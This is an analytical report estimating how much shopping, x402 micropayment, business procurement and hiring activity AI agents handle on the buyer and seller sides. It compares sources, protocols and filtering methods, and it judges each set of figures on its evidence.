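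虎嗅网's explanation is that the tedious part of shopping is deciding what to buy, not paying for it. Someone can buy tissues on Amazon in a minute, but comparing laptops or planning a trip abroad takes hours, and an agent can save most of that time. The mix of goods also matters, because travel raises the average whether a person or an agent is buying.

The large orders don't refute the prediction about small purchases, because that prediction was about which purchases buyers would let an agent make without their approval. Muse checks with its user before a purchase, so a buyer may be happy to let it research a $500 trip. Forter's definition of an agent order covers purchases made with and without the buyer's approval, since it requires only that the agent complete the purchase. To test the prediction, a payment company would have to report average order sizes separately for purchases that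 the buyer confirmed and those she did not.

For now, agents probably account for a larger share of online spending than of online orders. The reverse would be true if they took over household restocking, so a fall in the average value of agents' orders could be an early sign that people have started to delegate routine purchases.

### Who decides for the shop

In four out of five of these orders, the agent buys through a web page that people also use, with an ordinary checkout. A protocol makes buying easier for the agent but doesn't change the shop's decision, because the checkout still accepts orders at a posted price.

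Some of those prices come from a pricing algorithm, which may change them with stock levels or a competitor's prices. The algorithm sets the terms before any buyer arrives, and the shopping agent then decides whether to accept them, so the two programs share the decision. An agent that compares the same kettle at five shops may be choosing between prices set by five programs without communicating with any of them. The programs don't negotiate, but prices can still respond to what agents buy.

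Walmart's Agent Gateway lets customers use Muse to find and buy its products, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). The gateway adds a second decision-maker only if a model behind it can choose what to offer, change the price or refuse the sale. If it only passes on products and prices, the sale is no different from one on Walmart's website.

Many retailers also have their own shopping agents, but these mainly serve human customers, so they add only to the seller-side share. According to Salesforce figures reported in 金融界, orders placed through brands' shopping agents were worth 8% more than other orders and contained 23% more items, so the average item was about 12% cheaper. Salesforce also found that sales were growing seven times as fast at brands with such agents as at brands without them. After Cyber Week, it reported that sales at brands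 with agents were growing 69% faster, according to Agile Brand Guide. Neither comparison shows that the agents caused the growth, because retailers that can afford to build an agent are probably growing for other reasons too.

These cases lead to very different estimates of how much shopping is agent-to-agent. The broad count includes ordinary checkouts, so the online seller-side share is close to 100%. The joint share is then the buyer-side share, about 0.1% of spending, minus the orders that a person approved.

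That subtraction is large. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November, and it requests the user's approval before buying. ChatGPT placed another 18%, and OpenAI designed Instant Checkout around the buyer's confirmation. If people approved all of those orders and none of the rest, 29% of agent orders would remain, or about 0.03% of online spending. Using order counts to estimate spending is acceptable here because the main agents' average order values are similar. The true figure could be higher if some users let Muse buy without approval, or lower if Grok and the other agents usually request approval too.

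The narrow count includes only purchases where an AI agent also decides for the shop, and nobody has published how often that happens in retail. If it happened in one in ten of the remaining orders (an invented figure), the agent-to-agent share would be about 0.003% of online spending. Few merchants seem to be preparing for such purchases. In the PYMNTS survey, 10% had received a request from an AI platform or agent provider to work together, and fewer than three in ten would offer agents their full catalogue on the same terms as their own customers.

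According to 凤凰网, Chinese platforms more often build an assistant into the shopping app or connect one agent directly to another, while the platform's own systems handle the goods, delivery and returns. A built-in assistant avoids the blocks that shops place on outside agents, but it makes the buyer's side harder to classify because the company that runs the assistant also profits from the sale. A direct connection between a buyer's agent and a platform's agent is closer to what the narrow count covers than anything in Forter's data. American payment and fraud-prevention companies would see few of those deals, so a forecast of the global share needs a separate estimate for China.

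## Measuring payments between programs

Shops and card companies see agents' purchases but publish little about them. Payments on x402, a protocol that programs use to buy online services, settle on public ledgers, so anyone can count them. Several analysts' monthly totals range from about $5,000 to $2.59 billion. Nearly all of that gap comes from which payments they include, and card networks will face the same choices if they release figures.

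### What each protocol does

Companies often present agent payment protocols as rivals, but many of them do different jobs.

| Protocol | Job | Who runs it now |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Checkout inside an assistant | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Checkout inside an assistant | Google, with retailers |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed proof of what the user authorised | A FIDO Alliance working group |
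| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifying the agent to a shop | Visa |
| x402 | Payment for each request | The x402 Foundation |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Payment for each request | Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Messages between agents | The Linux Foundation |

ACP and UCP connect an assistant to a shop's checkout. OpenAI used ACP for Instant Checkout. In March 2026 it decided to close the service, according to the research firm Forrester, but Forter still recorded protocol orders from ChatGPT in November. Google launched UCP in January 2026 with Etsy, Shopify, Target, Wayfair and Walmart. An agent using Visa's protocol signs its web requests, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online research note. The signature identifies the agent to the shop but doesn't show what the buyer agreed to.

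A2A moves no money itself, but developers can fill that gap by adding AP2. Google developed AP2 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible for it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, similarly handed x402 to the Linux Foundation (2026), which opened the x402 Foundation in July with 40 members.

### One purchase under AP2

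Suppose a fan wants two concert tickets for at most $150 each as soon as they go on sale. Google gives limited-run tickets as its example in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, which introduced payments for users who are absent at the time of purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The fan's agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They state her limits, such as the event, the number of tickets and the top price.
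2. A trusted screen shows her the limits, checks her identity, perhaps by fingerprint, and signs both mandates. They name the agent's own cryptographic key, so another program can't use them. She then leaves.
3. When the sale opens, the agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the exact tickets and price.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that checkout and signs them with its key.
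5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the basket against her limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor verifies the token, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the limits don't settle the matter, the shop can return an error that brings the fan back to approve the basket herself.

Step 4 is useful to a forecaster because the signature on a closed mandate can be used to separate purchases that a person approved from those that a program decided. If the fan had been present, she would have approved the closed mandates on the trusted screen. Forter's order counts don't separate the two kinds of purchase. The signature is an imperfect measure because AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf, so a count would be accurate only if the provider had actually asked the user.

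AP2 could also help with the seller's side. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a participant "agentic" if a language model handles its communication, and merchants may or may not be agentic. Counting only payments to agentic merchants would come close to the narrow count. But even an agentic merchant must verify mandates in ordinary code, and its language model may only communicate with the shopping agent without affecting the sale.

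### One payment on x402

Suppose an agent researching a company needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a web-scraping service, charges one cent per query for this, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. When the agent's software requests the page, Firecrawl's server replies with the price and web status code 402, "Payment Required". The software signs an authorisation to move one cent in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request with the signature attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network fee (gas). The server then sends the text.

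Having a person approve the x402 purchase of a page would cost several times as much as the page. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that a confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds, which costs 3 to 10 cents at $25 an hour. It is therefore easy to tell whether a person approved each of most x402 payments, which is the hardest question in consumer shopping, but much harder to tell whether an AI agent made them.

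MPP avoids some ledger fees by grouping payments. An agent opens a session, makes as many payments as it needs and settles once at the end, so a thousand purchases can leave two entries on the ledger.

### From $52.7 million to the agents' part

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) added up x402 payments. Since May 2025, known facilitators had settled $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, $25.62 million remained.

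Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The permissive test keeps payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test keeps only those that also continued paying for months and either appeared in a public agent registry or paid more than one seller. Payers that passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5% of the screened total, or about $1.92 million, and those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000. Over roughly 16 months, these totals average about $120,000 and $10,000 a month. Hodge's own figure for what agents moved in 2026, $5,000 to $11,000 a month, is close to the strict test's average.

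Both tests can misclassify payers. An agent that buys one service at a fixed price looks like a script, as Hodge acknowledges, while a script that calls several services at different prices may pass for an agent. The registry doesn't help much. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most registry entries were placeholders, and that only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service.

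The one-dollar limit also has a large effect on the result. Payments above $1 carry 95% of the value sent through x402, according to Chainalysis data that Roy reports in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A test that keeps only payers who average less than a dollar will discard most of the money, whether or not agents spent it. If agents regularly buy $20 datasets, their true share could be well above 7.5%, so the permissive figure is not a safe upper limit.

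### Payments that only look like trade

Self-payments are a form of wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves, directly or through linked accounts, to make a market look busier. This is unusually cheap on x402 because facilitators pay the gas. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments they found on Base at a cost to facilitators of about $356,000. Services also have an incentive to inflate their activity, because public rankings list them by number of transactions.

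Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their money and where it went. They classified 21.2% of payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. A further 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and the remaining 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify. One group of 337 linked wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. This cost the operator about $6,900.

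Their estimate of genuine trade therefore ranges from $187,861 to $20.26 million, out of the $44.1 million that moved over 280 days. The lower figure counts only payments shown to go from an unlinked payer to a service in x402's main catalogue, so it omits private services that never joined the catalogue. The upper figure counts everything they could not prove was fictitious, including payments within linked groups, some of which may be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers.

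The lower figure is close to Hodge's $154,000, but this is weak confirmation because the two sums could consist of quite different payments. Ling and colleagues checked whether the money reached a known seller, while Hodge checked whether the payer behaved like an agent.

Levine, an investment partner at a16z crypto, describes a similar reduction over a single 30-day period. Bloomberg reported $24 million in agent payments, citing the protocol's website, x402.org. The analytics company Allium found about $3 million on the ledger. A filter from Artemis, another analytics company, then removed wallets that paid themselves or cycled funds, which left $1.6 million. Levine doesn't explain the drop from $24 million to $3 million, which came before any filtering for wash trading and accounts for most of the reduction. The $1.6 million still includes payments made by scripts, so it measures apparently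 real payments rather than agents' payments.

Artemis doesn't publish the details of its filter, because wash traders could use them to avoid detection, so outsiders can't check it. The filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm. Its results are also hard to reconcile. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on Artemis data, gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions by April 2026. But CryptoSlate, also using Artemis data, puts the busiest month at 4.85 million transactions, and twelve months at that peak would total only 58 million. The figures may differ because Artemis has kept revising its filter.

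### Why the totals disagree

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, reached the largest total because it counted the most kinds of payment. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (Bitquery, 2026) covers every signed USDC authorisation on five blockchains in August 2026. x402 relies on these authorisations, but so do shops, exchanges and bridges (which move tokens between blockchains). One bridging contract accounted for 88% of the $2.59 billion, leaving $317 million from all other sources.

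Ling and colleagues show how much the total on Base alone depends on which transfers are counted. Counting every USDC transfer by any address that had ever relayed a signed authorisation gives $42.3 billion. Counting only the signed authorisations gives $772 million, and requiring a known x402 facilitator gives $44.1 million.

Bitquery separated agents from other users mainly by price, treating payments of about a cent or less as agents' payments. By that rule, agents made 71% of the 18.3 million payments, but two loops produced 83% of the agent payments. On Base, one wallet paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, and on Polygon a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. The remaining agent payments numbered about 2.2 million a month, worth at most $22,000 a month if none was above a cent. Bitquery's figure of about $57,000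 for the value of agent payments on Base and Polygon together must be too low, because the one-cent loop on Polygon alone adds up to that much.

| Measurement | Payments covered | Before filtering | Monthly average after filtering | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Known facilitators, three blockchains, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $10,000 to $120,000 | Wash trading, sellers with few buyers, likely scripts |
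| Ling and colleagues | Known facilitators, Base, 280 days to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $20,000 to $2.2 million | Fictitious payments; for the lower figure, all but unlinked payments to listed services |
| Levine | x402 over 30 days | $24 million | $1.6 million | Wash trading |
| Bitquery | Signed USDC payments, five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | Up to about $22,000 | Larger payments and two loops |

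Methods that remove only wash trading leave one or two million dollars a month, while methods that also try to identify agents leave roughly $10,000 to $120,000. The criteria for identifying agents therefore affect the estimate more than the removal of wash trades does, and they are also the part of the method with the least evidence behind it.

The choice of which blockchains to include mostly affects the number of payments counted. Bitquery found 869,392 payments of a cent or less on Solana for one day in August in which someone else paid the network fee. At that rate, a month would have about 27 million, twelve times Bitquery's total for the other chains. But this method also counts spam, and the evidence conflicts on how concentrated Solana's payments are. No seller received more than 5.4% of that day's payments, whereas Ling and colleagues, who counted only payments through known facilitators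 up to June, found that one recipient received 64.5%. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports another 8 million x402 payments in a month on a blockchain that neither Hodge nor Bitquery covers.

Some headline figures are probably out of date. Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions* (2026) gave x402's monthly total in late August as 75.41 million transactions. But Cryptopolitan (2026) reported that the week of August 17 was the busiest of 2026 so far, with 8.7 million transfers worth $367,950. At that rate, the monthly total would be about 37 million. An undated article by Vaughn gives the same 75.41 million for "the last 30 days", so writers may be copying a counter that no longer updates.

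### Is it growing?

Chainalysis, which traces crypto payments, interprets the same ledger far more optimistically. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis had counted a total of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 by mid-2025, and that its head of research expects the trend to be exponential. But a cumulative total keeps rising even when monthly payments fall, and data from Ling and colleagues show that monthly payments on Base fell from 64 million in November 2025 to an average of about 4.4 million in the first half of 2026.

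Chainalysis's data on how people fund their wallets are better evidence. About 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier, which could mean that developers now use agents for continuing work. But wash traders also top up their wallets. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in the fictitious group stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 for wallets that paid advertised services. A long period of activity is therefore poor evidence that a payer is genuine.

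Activity recovered during 2026. Cryptopolitan's weekly count had been below one million in March. It is unclear how much of the increase came from agents, because the Base wallet that Bitquery excluded could alone have made about 1.8 million payments a week.

Even the larger estimates are small in dollar value compared with agents' shopping. Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders over four days in November, more than ten times the monthly value of x402 payments excluding wash trading. But there were perhaps 92,000 of those orders, fewer than the roughly 280,000 payments every four days implied by Bitquery's count of 2.2 million a month. Micropayments therefore matter mainly when the agents' share is measured by number of transactions rather than by value.

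### What a ledger cannot show

A blockchain records that one address paid another, but not whether a language model chose the purchase or a programmer hard-coded it in a script. Some of the usual signs of automation, such as tiny, identical payments at all hours, can't distinguish the two because AI agents also pay this way. The blockchain also doesn't show whether the seller delivered anything.

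The seller's role is just as unclear. Four Pillars (2026) suggests that x402 could support a market in which AI agents hire one another, and agents already pay AI models for help with tasks. But if the model's owner charges everyone the same price per answer, the sale is an ordinary fixed-price purchase and belongs only in the broad count. Most x402 sales are probably fixed-price. Ling and colleagues found that only 259 of about 25,000 listings in the main catalogue offered the protocol's dynamic-pricing option, and that the addresses behind them had earned at most $1,041 in total. On the narrow count, x402's contribution to the agent-to-agent share is close to zero.

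Card networks and payment processors could answer some of these questions by publishing the number and value of payments that agents started, alongside the totals for all online payments in the same period. Visa announced "hundreds" of agent transactions in December 2025 without a total to compare them with, according to Forrester. Networks and processors would also need to separate payments that the buyer approved from those made under standing authority. Alipay, the payment service linked to Alibaba, announced 120 million transactions through its AI payment product by February 2026, mostly for food and drink. Alibaba's protocol allows both instant payment and delegated authority, so readers can learn little about delegation from the count until Alipay reports the two separately.

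Networks should also count agents that type card numbers into ordinary shop pages, since these placed four in five of the consumer orders Forter detected in late November. Processors that handle MPP sessions would have to report the purchases inside each session. Shops would have to report whether the seller's model could change the price or refuse the order, and whether the buyer and seller have the same owner.

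### What announcements predict

New protocols and partners have been poor predictors of volume. Ling and colleagues compared daily x402 payments with dated events and found no visible effect from the release of the protocol's second version in December 2025. The largest sustained fall began on January 1, the day the main facilitator introduced a fee per payment, although some large operators were winding down at about the same time. MPP launched with more than 100 services, according to the blockchain data company Dune, but Visa counted only about $25,000 in payments over MPP's first few weeks. Walmart joined Instant Checkout and found that shoppers who had to buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its site.

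A list of partners is weak evidence partly because joining is so easy. Visa has its own protocol, contributed to MPP, endorsed UCP, belongs to the x402 Foundation and helps lead the group that develops AP2. A company that expected one protocol to win would not need to join them all. Alipay's count, by contrast, grew mainly inside Qwen, an assistant with a reported 300 million monthly users who could already order food there.

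Announcements are more useful for predicting what agents will be able to do. Until April 2026, AP2 had no way to prove that an absent user had authorised a purchase, so shops could not have relied on it to accept one. Whether an agent can pay without the user's approval still depends on the wallet or assistant. In May, Coinbase's Base network released a tool that lets agents propose x402 payments, but the user had to approve each one, according to CryptoSlate. A forecaster should revise the estimate only a little when another company joins a foundation, and much more when a widely used wallet lets people set a budget instead of approving each payment.

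## Measuring automation in business procurement

For decades, companies have given software standing authority to place orders within set limits, which few shoppers have yet given an AI agent. Electronic orders account for about half of US manufacturers' and wholesalers' sales of goods by value. Software probably makes the buyer's decision in about a tenth of those sales by value on the broad count, and in well under 1% on the narrow count.

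### Orders from computer to computer

Electronic data interchange (EDI) lets two companies' computers exchange purchase orders, invoices and shipping notices in a fixed format, so nobody has to retype them. Carmakers send automatic orders for parts this way.

EDI only carries the order. A separate program may decide to place it, usually with a rule such as

reorder level = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock.

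At a hypothetical plant that fits 400 sets of brakes a day, delivery takes three days and managers want 300 sets in reserve, so the software orders more when stock falls to 1,500 sets. A clerk could also read the stock report, choose a quantity and send an identical message, and official statistics do not distinguish between the two orders.

Those statistics go back to 1999. The table uses figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats 2019* (2021) and its earlier article, *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* (2021). Later figures come from Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, which reproduces them. The 2012 figure comes from MDM, a trade publication for distributors.

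| Year | Electronic share of manufacturers' shipments | Electronic share of wholesalers' sales, excluding manufacturers' own branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 18.1% | – |
| 2012 | – | 20.1% |
| 2018 | 67.4% | – |
| 2019 | 67.8% | 29.1% |
| 2023 | 67.6% | 32.0% |

Manufacturers' share rose by almost 50 percentage points in 19 years and then stopped at about two-thirds. Wholesalers' share grew by 1.3 points a year from 2012 to 2019 and by 0.7 points a year after that. A forecaster who assumes automation always continues towards 100% should be able to explain why growth in these shares slowed or stopped early.

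The Census Bureau defines e-commerce broadly. It includes orders sent by email and, for manufacturers, shipments to another plant of the same company, which this report does not count as deals. One version of the manufacturers' question, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Questions for Legacy Annual Surveys and the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, also covered goods "whose movement was controlled or coordinated over electronic networks", so a pallet ordered by phone and tracked by computer could qualify.

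Other errors could lower the figures. Hsieh, Blackburn and Ellis (2024), in *E-Commerce Exploratory Interviews for AIES*, interviewed 31 businesses that had completed the bureau's new survey. Many took "e-commerce" to mean sites like Amazon, and one left out bulk purchases by other businesses, the main thing the manufacturing and wholesale figures are meant to capture. In 2019 the weighted response rate for electronic sales was only 55% in manufacturing and 52% in wholesale, and the bureau estimated the rest from similar firms.

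### Decision or transmission

An order that a person types into a website or an email is a human decision, so the buyer-side share has to come mostly from EDI. According to Net Solutions, EDI carried 88% of US wholesalers' electronic sales in 2000, the last year for which the Census Bureau published a split. In Britain in 2019, EDI and websites each carried about £334 billion in sales. In Eurostat's 2024 data, EDI-type sales were 11% of EU firms' turnover and sales through websites and apps were 8%, so EDI made up about 58% of electronic sales.

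A rough estimate for the United States from these figures weights manufacturers' and wholesalers' 2023 electronic shares, including manufacturers' own sales branches, by their 2019 sales. Electronic orders then account for about 49% of the $14.4 trillion total. If 58% of that electronic portion is EDI, as in the EU, EDI orders account for about 28% of total sales.

Only some of the 28% consists of decisions by programs. A forecaster has to remove orders that a person wrote or approved, transfers within one company, and deliveries under a contract that had already fixed the quantities and dates. A just-in-time delivery to a car plant would be removed under the last criterion if the plant had promised to buy the parts, but not if it had only agreed a price for whatever it later ordered. The official figures don't separate any of these categories, so the forecaster has to judge how much to subtract.

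The supplier's side is easier to automate. A supplier's software can accept an order from a website or by EDI if the product code and price match the contract and the goods are in stock. The seller-side share should therefore be higher than the buyer-side share.

### An automated negotiation

Reordering software normally treats prices as fixed, but the software company Pactum sells agents that negotiate them. According to Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, a typical pilot begins with a file of 250 to 300 suppliers, with their contacts and current terms, and about 150 of these suppliers are selected. The buyer's procurement staff decide what to ask for, what range of answers is acceptable and which cases the agent must refer back to them. The agent then contacts all the selected suppliers at once.

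In one of Pactum's illustrations, the agent asks a supplier for a 2% year-end discount. The supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because that is within the buyer's limits. In another, a supplier that is paid after 30 days receives three proposals for later payment and agrees to 75 days in return for an invitation to every future tender. If a supplier insists on terms outside the buyer's limits, the agent has to refer the case to the procurement team.

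If an AI agent negotiates a 2% discount on $50 million of spending, it saves $1 million, but people or reordering software still decide what to buy with the remaining $49 million. A forecaster who counted the full $50 million as spending decided by the agent would credit it with fifty times the amount it had bargained over.

### From Walmart's trial to routine use

Walmart's Canadian business tested Pactum's chatbot for three months with suppliers of goods and services that it uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. These were small suppliers on standard terms that Walmart's buyers had little time to negotiate. Remko van Hoek and co-authors described the trial in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises the results. The trial included 89 suppliers and five buyers. The chatbot reached agreement with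 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports agreement with 68% of suppliers there and average savings of 3%. The chatbot could run 2,000 negotiations at once. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, people negotiated for the suppliers, so these deals count toward the buyer-side share but not the joint share. The trial also predates ChatGPT, so its chatbot probably belongs only in the broad count.

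Since then, some large companies have moved from trials to regular use, though few disclose volumes. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators "at scale". The three companies delegate different amounts to these systems. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement, so its deals would not count as decisions by a program. Vodafone's system is only semi-autonomous.

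| Case | Published volume | Who decides for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart Canada, trial | 89 suppliers in three months | Chatbot, within limits |
| Walmart, replenishment terms | None | AI system, within limits |
| Maersk, freight and other services | None | A person |
| Honeywell | More than 2,500 negotiations over nearly $500 million of spending | Pactum's agent, within limits |

Pactum says it has run more than 50,000 negotiations for over 50 companies and won $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. Honeywell's negotiations covered about $200,000 of spending each. If 50 companies had each put as much spending through Pactum as Honeywell, the total would be $25 billion, or 0.17% of a year's sales by US manufacturers and wholesalers. The real share is probably well below that, since Pactum features Honeywell as a success story and its totals may cover several years.

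Official surveys provide little information about purchasing. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees did, according to Net Solutions. The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one whose agent buys its packaging. Some agents also buy data and computing for their firms, but the per-request payments on public ledgers are far too small to affect a share of procurement measured by value.

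### When the supplier has a program too

The best figures on automation by both buyers and suppliers in the same deals come from Keelvar, which runs a platform that companies use to invite bids from suppliers. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, by Keelvar's founder, Holland, reports that agents ran 90% of the platform's bidding rounds in the three months to July 2026, up from 71% about a year earlier. Suppliers' own bidding programs first took part in December 2025, in 74 rounds. In July 2026 they took part in 1,420 rounds, about 8% of that month's total.

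July was unusually high, with nearly three times as many of these rounds as June. The three-month average was 668 out of roughly 17,000 rounds a month, or about 4%. This is an upper limit on Keelvar's agent-to-agent deals because Holland includes a round if at least one supplier's program bids, even if a human wins. Keelvar's agents end a round by recommending a winner, and customers can also require a person to approve any award above a spending threshold. Half of all rounds finish within about two hours of launch, so such approvals are probably rare or very quick.

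The suppliers' programs mostly calculate prices from formulas. A haulage firm enters its base rates, surcharges and volume discounts once, and the program then prices each request and responds to feedback on its bid. This works best for frequent, urgent purchases with standard pricing, such as spot freight, parcels and packaging. Formula-based bidding qualifies only for the broad count. Holland argues that language models do not remove the need for structured data such as rates and surcharges, so the narrow count may stay low here even if bidding between programs becomes normal.

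Keelvar's customers have chosen to pay for automation, so their 90% figure can't be generalized to other companies. But their experience helps show where growth comes from. Rounds run by people roughly tripled after 2023, to about 1,700 a month, while rounds run by agents rose from under 300 to more than 15,000. Holland says most of the agents' rounds would not have happened before because the purchases were too small to put out to bid. This fits Shahidi and colleagues' prediction that agents would add new deals.

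Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026) reports that HappyRobot's voice agents discuss freight rates by phone for DHL, Ryder and more than 70 other large logistics customers. These agents may be negotiating, and they come closer to the narrow count. However, the report doesn't give the number of calls or deals, and whoever answers the phone may well be human.

### Faster or slower than shopping

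Activant, which invests in procurement software, expects companies to adopt agents before consumers do, though it thinks Gartner's date of 2028 for near-universal use in business buying may be too early. It argues mainly that companies already have most of what an agent needs. EDI and online catalogues give it access to suppliers, approval systems record who may spend how much, and purchasing cards enforce the limits. A company can give an agent the same limits as a junior buyer, whereas a shopper has to decide whether to trust an agent with her money. Business orders also repeat, and few people enjoy placing them.

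Spending is concentrated in large purchases, which makes a fast rise in the value share less likely. According to Activant, small purchases involve 80–90% of a company's suppliers but only about 20% of its spending. If agents handled all of these small purchases and nothing else, the value share would reach only about 20%. Activant estimates that agents could handle a third to a half of spending in the near term, but that estimate also includes software renewals and other routine categories. The largest contracts are few, and each can justify days of a buyer's time and a second signature. Companies also need to show auditors who committed the money.

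Liability is another obstacle. In November 2025, three insurers, including AIG, asked US regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI agents from standard corporate policies. Suppliers that are hard to replace may also resist. Activant expects them to withhold prices from buyers' agents or ban the agents in contracts, while sellers of interchangeable goods will have little choice but to deal with them. If that is right, agents will spread first in freight, packaging and maintenance supplies, where Keelvar already sees both buyers and sellers using programs.

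### Estimates for late 2026

The table gives shares by value of the goods that US manufacturers and wholesalers sell. Every figure in it involves judgement.

| Share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer-side, broad count | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| Seller-side, broad count | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| Buyer-side, narrow count | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Seller-side, narrow count | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

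The assumption behind the broad buyer-side figures is that 15%, 40% or 75% of EDI orders by value are new deals between separate companies that no person approved. For the seller-side figures, it is that suppliers' software accepts 20%, 50% or 80% of all electronic orders without review. Including services would probably lower both sets of figures, since electronic orders accounted for only 7.6% of US service firms' revenue in 2019.

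The narrow figures have much weaker support. The middle buyer-side estimate is a little under a third of the 0.17% from the Honeywell calculation, because that calculation was generous and it is unclear how many of the agents use general AI models. The seller-side estimate is lower still because the suppliers' programs on Keelvar follow pricing formulas.

In the middle case on the broad count, random matching would put programs on both sides of about 2.6% of sales. The true joint share is probably closer to its upper limit of 11%, because a company can use EDI only with partners that also have it. A joint share of 8% would imply a matching ratio of about 3. On the narrow count, the joint share in the middle case cannot exceed 0.01%, whatever the matching ratio.

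## Measuring AI on both sides of hiring and other screening

Rejecting a job applicant involves no payment, but it affects who earns a wage. Programs now send some job applications and reject some of those that employers receive. On the broad count, programs probably make the decisions on both sides in about one in twenty online job applications, although the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.3% to 29%. Very few of those decisions lead to a hire, because people still make nearly all job offers.

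### Who decides at each step

Suppose an accountant gives an AI agent her CV and tells it to apply for any job within 20 miles that pays at least £40,000. The agent picks vacancies, writes a cover letter for each and submits the applications. An employer's software scores her application and either rejects it or adds it to a ranked list. A recruiter reads the top of the list, a person or an AI voice agent interviews the best candidates, and a manager decides whom to hire.

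*LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the assistant LinkedIn launched in June 2026 fills in application forms and adds cover letters. This adds to the applicant-side share only if the assistant also submits the form without asking the applicant.

The employer's side is harder to classify. LinkedIn's chief executive says its screening tool narrows the pool but rejects nobody automatically (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). But job ads posted through Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, attract about 254 applicants each (Fortune, 2026). If a recruiter reads only the 40 applications that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 214. Those rejections count as decisions by a program because no person had to review them.

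Recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby in Walker (2026), *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*. About 290 of those applications therefore end in rejection or silence. AI's share of hiring decisions depends on who operates the first filter if every decision counts equally, but on who makes the offers if decisions are weighted by wages.

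### How many applicants and employers use AI

Most job seekers use AI, but far fewer let it apply for them. Burleigh reports that nearly two-thirds use it for tasks such as writing CVs or practising for interviews. In a Greenhouse survey of Irish job seekers, 73% used AI in their search and 19% used agents that apply automatically. Irish Tech News' *Greenhouse report reveals 63% of Irish Job Seekers Find Market Cutthroat* does not make clear whether the 19% refers to all respondents or only to Generation Z.

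The share of applicants who use agents can be much lower than the share of applications that agents send. If, hypothetically, 5% of job seekers used agents and each sent five times as many applications as the average job seeker without one, agents would send about 21% of all applications.

Platform records measure applicants' use of AI more reliably than surveys do. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace. The site introduced an AI writing tool, and workers used it for 14% of the sampled applications submitted after ChatGPT's release. This is a minimum for AI writing, because the site can't detect text from outside tools. It is also weak evidence of delegation, because workers could edit the text before submitting it.

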